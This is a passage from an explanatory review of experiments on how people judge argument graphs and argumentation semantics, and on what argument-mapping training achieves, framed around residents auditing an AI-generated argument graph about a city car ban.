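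The graph shows a base score only as a number, so a wrong one can be hard to spot. Readers may object to a rumour with a score of 0.9, but they need evidence about pollution to decide whether S should have a score of 0.5 or 0.7. Mirsky and colleagues recommend that interfaces keep links to the evidence, which would at least let readers consult it.

The graph doesn't show that an argument is missing. Looking for arguments without attackers doesn't reveal the gap, because the program stops at a fixed depth and every ArgLLM graph therefore ends in such arguments. A reader can notice that N is missing only if they already know about the night shift.

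## Do people judge arguments the way the semantics do?

Readers may disagree with a verdict even when the graph is complete and the calculation is correct. If two trade reports contradict each other but both answer the shopkeepers' worry, grounded semantics leaves the car ban undecided. A resident who thinks the worry is answered whichever report is right may decide the program is broken, or may assume the graph contains another objection and look for it.

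Since 2010, researchers have compared people's judgments of arguments with the verdicts of different semantics. These experiments can identify verdicts that would surprise readers. They are less informative about how readers would react to those verdicts, because participants judged the arguments without seeing a computed verdict.

### An answered objection still does some damage

Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, ran the first of these experiments. They approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai and gave them short arguments like these:

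- **Claim:** The battery of Alex's car is not working, so the car will halt.
- **Objection:** The car got a new battery today, so its battery is working.
- **Reply:** The garage was closed today, so the car did not get a new battery.

The original car ban graph has this pattern. Participants rated the claim's conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true), first with the claim alone, then with the objection added, then with the reply as well. Across six such sets, the average rating fell from 5.9 to 4.0 and then rose to 5.2. The drop, the recovery and the remaining 0.7-point gap between the first and last ratings were all statistically significant.

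Dung's semantics predict that people's confidence in the claim will drop after the objection and recover after the reply. They don't predict that the recovery will be only partial, since they accept the claim both before the objection and after the reply. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that the objection prompted people to think of others that the reply didn't address.

The gradual formulas do predict a lasting loss, though of very different sizes. A separate group of 18 people rated the objections' conclusions at 5.1 alone and 4.1 after reading the replies. If these ratings and the claim's 5.9 are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they can serve as inputs to the formulas. Converted back to the seven-point scale, the results are:

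| | After the objection | After the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| DF-QuAD | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Quadratic Energy | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Euler-based | 5.6 | 5.7 |

DF-QuAD, the formula in the original ArgLLMs, lowers the claim's strength much more than these people lowered their confidence in it, while the Euler-based formula barely changes the claim's strength. This is a rough comparison of averages, and it assumes that confidence in a conclusion measures the same thing as an argument's strength.

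In a second study, with 47 people, Rahwan and colleagues gave some participants one reply to an objection and others two replies that contradicted each other. For example, one objection relied on Cody being a bird, and the two replies were that Cody is a rabbit and that Cody is a cat. Confidence recovered about as well with the contradictory replies as with a single one, whether or not people thought one reply was better than the other. This favours preferred semantics over grounded semantics, which would leave the claim undecided. But the Cody example makes it easier for confidence to recover, because someone can be unsure whether an animal is a rabbit or a cat and still be sure that it isn't a bird. Two trade reports that discredit each other's data might not reassure people as much.

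Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen (2021), in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, repeated the first study online. The 103 people who finished rated the claim 5.61 on its own and 5.21 after an objection and a reply to it, so the incomplete recovery held up in a larger sample. Another group saw all three arguments at once, so that no new objection could interrupt their trust in the claim, and rated it about the same, at 5.12. A third group first read the general rules behind the arguments, such as that a car halts if its battery isn't working. Their ratings were higher throughout, but the gap between the claim's rating alone and after the reply remained. Neither result supports the idea that a newly introduced objection sets off further doubts.

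Participants may also have interpreted the arguments as a different graph. "The car got a new battery" and "the car did not get a new battery" contradict each other, so a reader could reasonably think that the objection and the reply attack each other. The claim would then be in only one of the two preferred extensions, and a lower rating would be appropriate. Guillaume and colleagues mention earlier tests in which people more often read attacks of this kind as mutual than as one-way.

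Whatever its cause, the effect gives designers of argument graphs a reason to hide objections. Rahwan and colleagues advise that persuasive software may do better not to reveal an objection, even one it can answer. An auditing tool should show the objection, even though doing so somewhat lowers the reader's confidence in a sound conclusion.

### The same pattern about different subjects

Dung's semantics give the same verdict on any two disputes with the same pattern of attacks. In *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren (2014) tested whether people do the same, using a related formal system that also represents reasons for preferring one argument to another. They recruited people online, excluded those who failed a short English test, and gave each of the remaining 161 participants one of eight short texts.

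In the basic texts, two sources disagree and there is a reason to trust the second more. For example, two weather services give different forecasts, and the second is known to be more accurate. The formal system accepts the second source's claim. The extended texts add a reason for doubt, such as a newspaper report that the second service has cut its forecasting budget, and the system then leaves the dispute undecided. The table gives the percentage of participants who chose the answer the system predicts.

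| Subject | Basic text: trust the second source | Extended text: can't decide |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | 50.0 | 63.2 |
| Political debate | 63.2 | 68.4 |
| Buying a used car | 68.2 | 52.4 |
| Romantic relationship | 68.8 | 16.0 |

The predicted answer was the most common one in seven of the eight texts. The exception was the extended text about romance, where 48% sided with the first source and 36% with the second. This may be because people are less willing to suspend judgment about relationships, or because this text had a slightly different logical structure from the others.

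The weather and car texts have identical structures, so they are a better test of whether content matters. Adding the reason for doubt changed people's answers significantly for the car but not for the weather, partly because 45% were already undecided about the basic weather text. Most of these people gave reasons specific to the subject, such as "All weather forecasts are notoriously inaccurate." Those who were undecided about the car mostly said they lacked information. With only about 20 people per text, the percentages are imprecise, but the explanations show that participants added an argument that wasn't in the text or in the formal system's calculation.

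In *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, Polberg and Hunter (2018) used another experiment to argue that models of human argument need support relations and degrees of belief, because attacks and a simple accept-or-reject verdict leave too much out. They also observed that new and correct information doesn't necessarily change people's beliefs. A resident might therefore read B, the argument that trade held up in comparable cities, have no reply to it, and still worry just as much about the shops.

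People may also disagree about the links between arguments. *Epistemic Graphs for Representing and Reasoning with Positive and Negative Influences* (Hunter, Polberg and Thimm, 2019) gives the example of two train passengers whose travel app shows that the train will be on time. Jill trusts the app, so she takes its message as support for the conclusion that the train will be on time. Jack has learned to ignore the app, so he accepts that it shows this message but thinks the message has no bearing on when the train will arrive. A graph with a support arrow from the message to the conclusion would represent Jill's reasoning but misrepresent Jack's.

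### Which attacks do people see?

Guillaume and colleagues checked this by asking 130 students to draw the attacks before judging the arguments. Each student first answered alone, then discussed the arguments in a group of three to five, then gave a final answer alone. The arguments followed the three patterns from the car ban example: a single reply to an objection, two contradictory replies, and three replies that attack each other in a ring.

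In one set, a 1972 encyclopedia says that amylase is an enzyme, and a 2006 article says that it isn't. Two studies from 2011 correct the 2006 article, but one concludes that amylase is a biologically active enzyme and the other that it is an inactive one.

Working alone, students drew 63.92% of the attacks that the researchers intended, and after the discussion they drew 80.15%. From the start, they left out 79.75% of the arrows that didn't belong, and discussion hardly changed this. People reading an argument graph for the first time may therefore be more likely to miss a conflict than to imagine one. Mutual attacks were especially hard. Only 55% of students ended up drawing one of the two arrows between the contradictory replies, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Yet that arrow can determine whether the claim is accepted under grounded semantics.

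The students then marked every argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. These were the most common final answers:

| Pattern | Students | Claim | Objection | Replies | Semantics that predict this |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | 45 | Accept | Reject | Accept | Grounded, preferred, CF2 |
| Two contradictory replies | 60 | Accept | Reject | Undecided | Preferred, CF2 |
| Three replies in a ring | 25 | Accept | Reject | Undecided | CF2 |

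Students had given the same answers for contradictory replies before the discussion. With the ring, they had at first tended to reject the claim, and most of their answers were no more consistent than chance. Even with a single reply, their first judgments of the claim didn't differ significantly from an even spread across the three options.

Overall, CF2 correctly predicted 72.4% of final judgments, preferred semantics 68.0% and grounded semantics 49.2%. Guessing would get 33%. The evidence against grounded semantics is fairly strong because it comes from several sets of arguments. CF2's lead over preferred semantics is less certain. Their predictions differ only on the claim and the objection in the ring, which 25 students judged in a single set of arguments. Of the 50 final judgments, 28 agreed with CF2, 6 with preferred semantics and 16 with neither. The students had also just tried to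 reach a consensus in groups of five, so some may have adopted their group's view without being convinced.

Students' judgments didn't follow closely from their own drawings. CF2 predicted only 63.6% of students' final judgments when applied to the graph each student had drawn, less than when applied to the intended graph. Many students apparently judged the sentences directly instead of working out the answer from the arrows. Someone auditing an AI's graph might do the same, and then a correct drawing wouldn't ensure they understood the verdict.

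### Twelve graphs and a treasure island

Real disputes often produce larger graphs. *Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2019) used twelve, with three to eight arguments each. The 61 students imagined searching for treasure on an island where some inhabitants lie. In a typical argument, Greg says that Hans is untrustworthy and that there is treasure in front of the well. Because the setting was invented, students could not rely on what they knew about the subject. Each set of arguments came with a drawing of the attacks, and students again discussed it in a group before giving a final answer.

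Cramer and Guillaume first checked whether each judgment was consistent with the same student's judgments of the argument's attackers. Under all the semantics in the study, students should accept an argument if they reject all its attackers, reject it if they accept any attacker, and not accept it if they are undecided about an attacker. Students followed these rules in 86.7% of their judgments. The researchers excluded twelve students from further analysis because they broke the rules in more than a fifth of their answers.

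The remaining 49 seemed to use two strategies. Twenty-two marked arguments as undecided whenever there was some reason for doubt, as grounded semantics does for 48 of the 60 arguments. The other 27 gave at least one consistent answer that grounded semantics doesn't predict. The table shows the percentage of judgments that each semantics predicted correctly.

| Semantics | All 61 students | The 49 consistent students | The 27 who departed from grounded |
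|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 74.97 | 82.79 | 73.09 |
| Preferred | 68.42 | 75.17 | 73.70 |
| CF2 | 75.46 | 82.24 | 79.75 |

In the last column, the comparison between CF2 and grounded semantics is partly circular, because the researchers selected these students for disagreeing with grounded semantics. CF2's six-point lead over preferred semantics is more informative, because they did not use disagreement with preferred semantics to select students.

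Grounded semantics matched students' judgments far better here than in the earlier experiment. Cramer and Guillaume think the more complex graphs and the fictional setting made the task harder, so more students simplified it by choosing "undecided". They had not tested this explanation. If they are right, the semantics that best matches people's judgments depends on how hard the task is, and could change for the same person as an AI model adds arguments.

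In both experiments, the instructions taught participants an important part of the formal method. Guillaume and colleagues told students to ignore what they knew about the subject and to accept an argument unless another gave a reason to reject it. To discourage guessing, they also said that there was a correct answer, although the semantics give different answers for two of the three patterns. The treasure hunters learned to trust islanders unless they had good reason not to, and saw worked examples with two arguments. The results therefore show that students can mostly apply these rules after a short explanation, but not that people accept unanswered arguments by default. The reaction to the weather forecasts suggests that people often don't.

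An auditor needs to follow such instructions when checking whether a program calculated correctly. For that task, a resident has to set aside any doubts about B and ask what follows from the graph. But the resident has to ignore the instructions and consider those doubts when deciding whether B belongs in the graph.

### A semantics designed partly to fit people

CF2 had one clear failure in the island experiment, a graph with a ring of six arguments. Among the 27 students who departed from grounded semantics, only 33% of judgments of this graph agreed with CF2, and 60% agreed with preferred semantics and others that accept every other argument in such a ring. (About half of the 27 would have seen the graph, because each student received only six of the twelve.)

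Cramer and van der Torre designed SCF2 to keep CF2's successes and avoid this failure. It works in three steps:

1. Delete any argument that attacks itself.
2. Divide the remaining arguments into groups and work through them in the direction of the attacks, as CF2 does.
3. Within each group, choose a largest possible conflict-free set from those that satisfy an extra condition.

The condition concerns odd cycles, which are rings with an odd number of arguments. Let x⁻ be the set of x's attackers. If neither x nor any of its attackers is in an odd cycle, then

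E ∩ x⁻ = ∅ ⇒ x ∈ E.

A set that contains none of x's attackers must contain x. In the ring of six, this rules out CF2's set of just the first and fourth arguments, because that set would also have to contain the third. Only the two sets of alternating arguments remain. On the three car ban graphs, SCF2 gives the same extensions as CF2.

SCF2 also satisfies a principle that CF2 and preferred semantics violate on some graphs. Under this principle, deleting an argument that every extension attacks must not change the extensions. Cramer and van der Torre reason that everyone in the debate would reject such an argument, so nobody would bring it up. The principle would stop a model from influencing the verdict by adding an objection that every coherent position rejects.

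The evidence that SCF2 matches people's judgments better is still thin. It predicted the students' judgments slightly better than CF2 and grounded semantics, but the differences weren't statistically significant. SCF2 was designed partly because of the ring of six, so its success on that graph isn't an independent test. In a 2019 report, Cramer and van der Torre themselves call the empirical findings preliminary and say future studies will need to test how robust they are.

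### Should the rule follow the reader?

Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues question whether such experiments can show which semantics is right. A semantics is a standard for how people should reason, and people often reason badly. Psychologists have repeatedly shown that people misjudge probabilities, but nobody revises probability theory to match.

In the car battery experiment, people trusted a claim less after reading an objection, even when they had also read a reply to the objection. Their caution was reasonable if they were thinking of other possible objections. But if a semantics copied this habit and lowered a claim's standing for every objection, anyone could weaken a sound argument by raising bad ones. Even SCF2, which was designed with people in mind, departs from their judgments on some points, such as its rule about arguments that every extension attacks.

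In their 2010 paper, Rahwan and colleagues defended such experiments by pointing out how much researchers rely on intuition to choose between semantics. Researchers invent an example, decide which verdict seems right, and reject any semantics that gives a different one, until someone invents an example that supports the opposite choice. General principles help, but they also come from researchers' sense of what correct reasoning looks like. An experiment can at least test whether other people share that sense.

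Henry Prakken, who co-wrote the replication, gives the experiments a more modest role. He holds that a standard for reasoning should be "cognitively plausible", which Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues explain as meaning that it is stated in terms that are natural to people and not too difficult to follow. Such a standard can still disagree with the conclusions people would reach unaided. Long division, for example, meets this requirement, although few people would get the same answers by guessing.

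This seems the right test for an auditing aid, because readers need to understand a verdict well enough to check it. The consistency rules in the island experiment come close to passing, at least for students who had instructions, a drawing and a group to talk to. CF2 and SCF2 predicted many of the students' answers, but they are harder to judge because the students didn't have to learn or apply their definitions, which require dividing a graph into groups and, for SCF2, finding its odd cycles. Grounded semantics gives an unpopular verdict on two contradictory reports, but a program can explain it in one sentence: each report is in dispute, so neither can settle the worry about the shops. A resident who thinks that rule too cautious can then object to the rule itself without suspecting an error in the calculation.

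## What does training in argument mapping achieve?

In the treasure-island experiment, most students could apply consistent rules to a graph after a short explanation. Philosophy teachers have tried much longer training, in courses where students draw argument maps for weeks. These maps have no computed verdict, so the courses provide evidence only about splitting arguments into claims and drawing them.

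### What students do in a mapping course

In the most common exercise, students read a short text and draw the argument it contains. This can be surprisingly difficult even for philosophers, as van Gelder writes in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (2015). Suppose a newspaper columnist argues that closing the city centre to cars would clean up the air, and that shopkeepers needn't fear losing customers because trade held up in comparable cities. A student would work through the column like this:

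1. Take the text apart. It contains the recommendation (C), the claim about pollution (S), the shopkeepers' worry (A) and the evidence from other cities (B).
2. Place each claim. S goes under C as a reason, A goes under C as an objection, and B goes under A.
3. Supply missing premises. The columnist never states the principle that makes cleaner air a reason for the ban, so the student adds it and marks it as unstated.
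4. Group premises that need each other. S and the principle form one reason, because neither supports C alone. A claim about quieter streets would be a separate reason.
5. Get a teacher's comments, correct the map, and start on a harder text.

A QBAF has no equivalent of the fourth step. If S and the principle appear as two separate supporters of C, S still counts as support for C after a user rejects the principle, even though S gives no reason for the ban without it.

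### A seminar at Princeton

In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) evaluated a 12-week argument mapping seminar for first-year students at Princeton. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 students took it, in seven classes of 15. The students worked in twos and threes, with help from instructors, on passages from philosophy papers, many of them about disputed questions such as abortion and free will. The instructors rarely explained the readings because they wanted students to work out the arguments themselves.

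For the first four weeks, the homework consisted of partly completed maps, with less and less filled in. After that, students drew maps from scratch. They discussed their drafts with the instructors and revised them before handing them in, then received detailed written comments but no grades. Cullen and colleagues designed the course to include at least ten hours of practice a week, or about 120 hours in total. Common mistakes included drawing premises that depend on each other as independent reasons, and leaving out important assumptions.

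At the start and end of the semester, students in the seminar answered Logical Reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The questions were about short written arguments on subjects very different from those in the seminar. A comparison group of 56 first-year students who weren't in the seminar took the same tests.

Seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, while the comparison group's scores rose by only 0.5. This is an effect size of 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.04. (An effect size, written d or g, is a difference divided by the spread of the scores. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.)

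The seminar students had started slightly lower, with 15.9 correct answers against 17.4. Low scorers tend to improve more on a second attempt, partly because some of them were unlucky on the first. After Cullen and colleagues adjusted for starting scores, the seminar's advantage shrank from 2.1 questions to 1.5, which was still statistically significant.

They also compared essays by 15 seminar students with 44 essays from a large introductory philosophy course. Both groups had the same readings and essay topics for one unit. A grader who didn't know who had written each essay, or what the study was testing, scored them on nine-point scales. The seminar students' average scores were higher than the introductory students' for structure (6.7 against 5.3), accuracy (6.9 against 5.5) and understanding the arguments (7.5 against 5.8). The overall effect size was 0.87.

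These measures suit contested questions well because a grader can judge whether a student has understood Thomson's defence of abortion without knowing whether abortion is wrong. But the essay result is less certain than the test result, because its confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.48 and there were no essays from before the course to show whether the groups started out equal.

### What the comparison can't settle

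Princeton's enrolment rules prevented Cullen and colleagues from assigning students to the seminar at random. They tried to recruit comparison students who had wanted to take the seminar but hadn't got a place, which makes it less likely that the two groups differed in ability or interest. The groups also had similar test scores and intended subjects of study. Still, seminar students rated the course 4.9 out of 5, and their enjoyment may have made them try harder on the final test than the comparison students, most of whom took it for $20.

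Even with random assignment, the study couldn't have shown that the maps caused the improvement. Seminar students had small classes, weekly individual feedback and a semester of training in analysing arguments, whereas comparison students had no such training. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how much of the gain came from visualisation. Students who did the same work with numbered lists might have improved just as much.

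*The Evaluation of Argument Mapping as a Learning Tool* (Dwyer, 2011) compared a six-week critical-thinking course that used argument maps with one that used hierarchical outlines, which arrange claims as indented text, and with no course. Both trained groups did better than the untrained group on inductive reasoning, so at least that gain didn't require a diagram. Dwyer later found that an online mapping course improved students' argument analysis and verbal reasoning, but compared it only with no course.

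### How large are the gains in other courses?

Van Gelder pooled 26 studies of one-semester courses that used mapping and found an average effect size of about 0.7. The average was 0.85 in the 15 most intensive courses. He helped develop a mapping method and software at the University of Melbourne, so he isn't a neutral judge. He describes the analysis as work in progress, and many of the studies were unpublished.

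For comparison, in 2015 Abrami and colleagues pooled studies of all kinds of critical-thinking teaching. The average effect across those studies was 0.30, according to *Critical thinking as an instructional goal* (2023), a summary for teachers by Clearing House Unterricht at the Technical University of Munich.

| Teaching | Who is compared | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton mapping seminar, LSAT questions | Seminar students and others | 0.71 |
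| Mapping courses, 26 studies | Same students before and after | 0.7 |
| Intensive mapping courses, 15 of the 26 | Same students before and after | 0.85 |
| A semester of university without special training | Same students before and after | 0.11 |
| Critical-thinking teaching of all kinds | Mostly trained and untrained students | 0.30 |
| The same, with applied problems, discussion and mentoring | Mostly trained and untrained students | 0.57 |

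Before-and-after comparisons of students make mapping look more than twice as effective as ordinary critical-thinking teaching, but they also count whatever the students would have learned anyway. Van Gelder subtracts the gain of 0.11 for a semester at university and gets a benefit of about 0.6. Study design probably doesn't explain most of the remaining gap between mapping and ordinary teaching, since Clearing House Unterricht gives average effects of 0.39 for before-and-after studies and 0.30 for true experiments.

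The choice of test may matter more. According to Cullen and colleagues, most earlier studies of mapping used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, whose two versions share identical or barely altered questions. When researchers gave students both that test and LSAT questions, the effects were a third as large on the LSAT. If that held for all 26 studies, van Gelder's effect size of 0.7 would fall to between 0.2 and 0.3, about the same as in other critical-thinking courses.

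Cullen and colleagues avoided this problem by using the LSAT, so their result is the strongest evidence for mapping courses. The fairest comparison for their Princeton seminar is the last row of the table (0.57), because the teaching there also combined discussion with individual guidance. The seminar's effect was higher, at 0.71, but 0.57 is well within its confidence interval. The seminar is therefore good evidence that intensive teaching with maps works, but weak evidence that it works better than equally intensive teaching without them.

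### How much depends on practice?

Other researchers have often got weaker results than the Melbourne group. In an earlier blog post, van Gelder replied that independent studies used argument mapping but neglected practice, which he considered the most important part of the Melbourne method, "Lots of Argument Mapping Practice". He thought this was usually because practice takes so much of teachers' time, and he predicted that students who hardly practised would make negligible gains.

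This reply is plausible, and it fits the larger gains in his intensive courses. But the teachers of those courses were also highly skilled at mapping, so practice may not explain all of the gains. The reply also makes the method hard to test, because a defender can respond to any disappointing study by saying that the students didn't practise enough. To avoid this, researchers would have to specify beforehand how much practice is required, and ideally assign students at random to different amounts.

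A more recent meta-analysis, from May 2026, pooled 14 studies of argument visualisation tools in higher education. According to an announcement from Fairleigh Dickinson University, where one of the authors works, the tools significantly improved critical thinking and academic writing, especially for people learning English as a foreign language (FDU, 2026). The gains were largest when teachers combined the tools with focused, step-by-step instruction, and smaller when they used the tools throughout a course. The announcement gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't show how big either difference was.

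Abrami and colleagues' data show a similar pattern for critical-thinking teaching in general. Courses lasting between an hour and two days had an average effect of 0.66, compared with 0.27 for semester-long courses. But only 13 studies covered courses that short, and the differences between course lengths weren't statistically significant. Short courses may also look better because students take the test while the lesson is still fresh. Neither result refutes van Gelder, since a focused course can include a lot of practice, but they do make it doubtful that more hours always produce larger gains.

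Studies of argument mapping are often too weak to show what training achieves. *Charting the field* (2025), a review of 45 studies of argument visualisation in higher education, found that 34 were quasi-experiments and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. The studies measured success in many ways, including standard tests, course grades, essays and the maps themselves, so their results are hard to combine. Sixteen either gave students no training or didn't mention any, 18 mainly taught them how to use the software, and only 11 taught them how arguments are put together. The reviewers conclude only that the tools are probably effective in limited, controlled teaching settings.

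### Reading a map that someone else made

Students in all these courses built maps, whereas Dwyer tested the effect of only reading them. First-year psychology students in Galway attended a lecture that introduced argument maps. Two weeks later, they studied an argument either as a map or as ordinary text containing the same statements.

In the first experiment, 400 students had ten minutes to study arguments about whether computers can think. Dwyer then took the materials away and gave them two tests. In the first test, students recalled reasons and objections. In the second, they judged whether each of 12 statements supported or opposed the main claim, so guessing would score 6 on average. A second experiment repeated this with 131 students. In a third, students read about whether aggression has biological causes, and took the recall test straight away and again a week later. The table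 shows average scores for arguments with 30 statements.

| Test | Text | Colour map | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, first experiment (out of 28) | 6.4 | 7.9 | Yes |
| Recall, second experiment, lecture hall (out of 28) | 5.8 | 8.0 | Yes |
| Support or oppose, first experiment (out of 12) | 7.3 | 6.5 | No |
| Support or oppose, second experiment, lecture hall (out of 12) | 7.1 | 6.6 | No |
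| Recall, third experiment, immediately (out of 24) | 7.8 | 10.8 | Yes |
| Recall, third experiment, a week later (out of 24) | 6.3 | 7.6 | No |

Students who read an argument as a map at first remembered more than those who read it as text, but the advantage had largely faded a week later. Map readers were no better at saying which side a statement was on, and both groups did only slightly better than guessing. Recall was also much worse in both formats when the argument had 50 statements instead of 30. Some tools can generate graphs of 73 arguments, and readers may remember little of a graph that large.

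The support-or-oppose test resembles the first task of an audit, following the reasons. For example, to classify B correctly, a reader has to remember that it attacks an objection to the ban. Dwyer suggests that people may need training in analysing arguments before maps can help them do this. The statements may also have been worded unclearly, though equally so in both versions.

Dwyer's students answered from memory, but someone auditing an AI's answer can keep the map on the screen and trace the arrows from B to A to C. A visible map may therefore still help people find errors, even though reading a map once didn't give the students a better grasp of the argument than reading text did.

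A fourth experiment tested a task between reading a map and building one. Dwyer gave 136 students a text on gun rights and asked them to fill in 12 blank boxes in a map, fill in 12 blank lines in an outline, or write a summary. On a recall test out of 24, the map group averaged 9.4, the outline group 7.8 and the summary group 4.8. The map group did clearly better than the summary group (effect size 1.30), but not reliably better than the outline group. Dwyer concludes that arranging the claims in a hierarchy may matter more for memory than drawing them as a diagram.

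### From the classroom to an AI's answer

Unlike a Princeton student, a resident who asks a chatbot about the car ban gets a map for which the model has already selected the claims, drawn the links and left out some premises. The resident may read it only once, with no teacher to point out a misunderstanding. If van Gelder is right that mapping courses work because students practice, their results give little reason to expect much from reading one map.

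The courses may be more relevant to training auditors. Students who have repeatedly corrected misplaced claims and missing assumptions in their own maps might be quicker to notice the same faults in a model's map. Cullen and colleagues' students also improved on ordinary written arguments, so this training might help people check an AI's prose without a graph. But nobody in these studies checked an AI's reasoning, and answering LSAT questions is different from noticing that a model has left out the night-shift workers.

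The time needed for training would also limit who could benefit. A hospital or law firm might pay for weeks of training for staff who check AI advice every day, but few residents would spend 120 hours learning to map arguments before a vote on the city centre. Van Gelder also considers the shortage of skilled teachers a key obstacle to wider use of mapping courses.

A less demanding option is to have readers build part of the map. Before showing where the model put B, a program could ask the resident whether B answers the worry about shops or gives a separate reason for the ban. A wrong answer would reveal a misunderstanding early, and a disagreement with the model might expose a mislabelled link. Dwyer's fill-in experiment suggests that this could help people remember the argument, but it didn't test comprehension or include any errors to find.

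## How much of the formalism must readers know?

Someone who only wants to check a finished graph might manage with much less training than a mapping course provides. They would still need to understand four things, listed here from least to most demanding:

1. What an arrow means. In most everyday diagrams, an arrow means "leads to", but here it marks an attack or a support.
2. That a defeated attacker no longer counts. Once B defeats A, the worry about shops is no longer a reason against the ban. (In a weighted graph it may still count, but for less.)
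3. What a base score is. A person or a model chose B's score of 0.6, and readers who mistake it for a result of the calculation won't think to question it.
4. That another semantics could give another verdict. With identical arguments and scores, DF-QuAD favoured the ban and the Euler-based formula opposed it. Readers can ask why a program uses one formula without being able to work through it, but only if they know that somebody chose it.

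Two experiments have tested whether a drawing helps ordinary readers with the first two, and they disagree.

### Sixteen exercises after a short lesson

Vesic and colleagues recruited 98 master's students in special education and rehabilitation at the University of Belgrade, none of whom knew any computer science or argumentation theory. All took a tutorial with three examples, each with three short arguments and their graph.

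Participants then answered three control questions, in which they read a text and picked the matching graph from three options. In one text, Joe says he saw Sophie at the Palais Garnier at 8 pm. Romana says there was a protest at the Eiffel Tower. Dick says he was with Sophie on the Champs-Élysées at 8 pm, and that Romana is a compulsive liar. Joe's and Dick's statements therefore attack each other, and Dick's also attacks Romana's. Only about 75% of participants chose the right graph, although they had just had a lesson on what the arrows mean.

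In the main part, students rated the arguments in 16 short sets from 1 (very weak) to 4 (very strong). One group of 57 students saw each text with its graph, and the other 41 students saw only the text. The paper's tables swap these two numbers, but its body text and percentages match the numbers given here. The next table shows how often each group followed the principles for graded semantics.

| Principle | Text only | Text and graph |
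|---|---|---|
| Independence: unrelated arguments change nothing | 73.1% | 88.8% |
| Anonymity between disputes: the same arrows give the same ranking | 24.9% | 63.5% |
| Anonymity within a dispute: arguments in matching positions are equal | 71.5% | 91.4% |
| Void precedence: arguments without attackers beat those with attackers | 47.3% | 73.0% |
| Maximality: arguments without attackers get the top rating | 38.8% | 57.2% |

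All five differences are statistically significant, and most are large. The graph group also did better on all 44 items, and the difference was significant on 27 of them.

The biggest gain was in treating alike two disputes that have the same arrows. In one dispute, two historians disagree about whether a painter's only wife was Serbian or Polish, and both contradict Roger, who says the painter had several wives. In the other, two detectives disagree about whether Carla killed Charlotte with a pistol or a knife, and both contradict Carla's son, who says she is innocent. Vesic and colleagues think people struggle to see this shared structure without a drawing.

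Seeing that the two disputes share a structure helps someone check a calculation, since the semantics must treat them alike. It could hinder the rest of an audit, because a son vouching for his mother has a motive that Roger lacks. An auditor should notice that difference, but in the experiment, ignoring it counted as a success.

Students followed maximality, the principle that unattacked arguments get the top rating, least often when they had graphs. One set of arguments included the unattacked claim that the tennis association should give more money to young players. Only 21% of the graph group gave the top rating to both this claim and the set's other unattacked argument. Vesic and colleagues suggest that participants drew on their own beliefs.

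Students who did better on the control questions also followed void precedence more often, with a correlation of 0.47 in both groups. Understanding the arrows may have helped them, or they may have been more careful throughout.

### One exercise without a lesson

Vesic and both co-authors later joined Petrović and colleagues in a much larger online experiment, with 1,048 paid participants from the UK and the US. Participants had no tutorial and saw only one set of three arguments, which they rated from 1 (weak) to 5 (strong). The researchers had planned for four minutes, but people took 100 seconds on average.

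Some participants read a neutral text about the weather:

- **Claim:** It's not going to rain today.
- **Objection:** Look at all these clouds, it will rain.
- **Reply:** Those are cumulus clouds, which don't produce rain.

Others read a text designed to provoke a bias towards natural things. The claim was that it doesn't matter whether you drink natural or lab-produced water. The objection was that natural things are healthier, and the reply was that the two kinds of water are chemically identical. Some readers of each version also saw the graph.

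To follow simple reinstatement, participants had to rate the claim above the objection, and the reply at least as high as the claim. In each of the four groups, between 10.3% and 16.5% did so, and the graph made no significant difference. Someone choosing ratings at random would do so 16% of the time.

The answers followed a pattern, though. People who saw the weather text with a graph gave the claim an average of 2.34, the objection 3.17 and the reply 4.12. Without the graph, the averages were 2.30, 3.16 and 4.14. Both groups rated the claim lower than the objection, even though the reply had answered that objection.

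Participants followed void precedence more often, in 44.4% to 69.8% of cases depending on the group. Again the graph made no significant difference, but the text about water reduced the odds of following the principle by 71% (95% confidence interval: 23% to 89%). This was mainly because people rated the reply about chemistry lower than the reply about clouds, although neither had an attacker.

A technical error left the groups very unequal, with 116, 398, 400 and 133 people, which made real differences harder to detect. Still, the averages were nearly identical, so it is unlikely that the graph had a large effect on ratings of the weather text. The study also used only one text for each kind of content, so the difference between them may have little to do with naturalness. Perhaps people found the fact about cumulus clouds more convincing.

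### Was it the lesson?

Petrović and colleagues suggest that people may need a tutorial to learn what a graph means and how it bears on their ratings. This is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it. The earlier experiment didn't either, because both of its groups took the tutorial. The tutorial alone therefore can't explain why one group did better, though it may have enabled that group to use the graphs.

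The participants also differed. The first experiment used master's students on a statistics course, who averaged 26 years old and took part for course credit. The second used members of the public, who averaged 41, and many of them probably wanted to finish quickly. Students may also be more used to reading unfamiliar diagrams.

Differences in the task could matter just as much. People get more practice from sixteen sets of arguments than from one. Reinstatement is also harder than void precedence, because readers have to follow two arrows instead of looking for an argument that no arrow points to. The added difficulty can't be the whole explanation, since in the second experiment the graph didn't help with void precedence either.

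The word "strength" may also have affected the ratings. Someone could believe "It's not going to rain today" and still call it a weak argument because it gives no reason. In the car battery experiment, each claim came with a reason, and people rated their confidence in the conclusion. That confidence largely recovered after the reply. Petrović and colleagues wonder whether showing all three arguments at once affected the ratings, but this seems less likely because Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues got similar ratings whether they showed arguments together or one by one.

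Researchers could separate these explanations by varying the lesson and the graph independently, using one group of people and one set of arguments. Until someone does this, designers have good reason to include a short lesson, which takes little time, but they have no proof that it will work.

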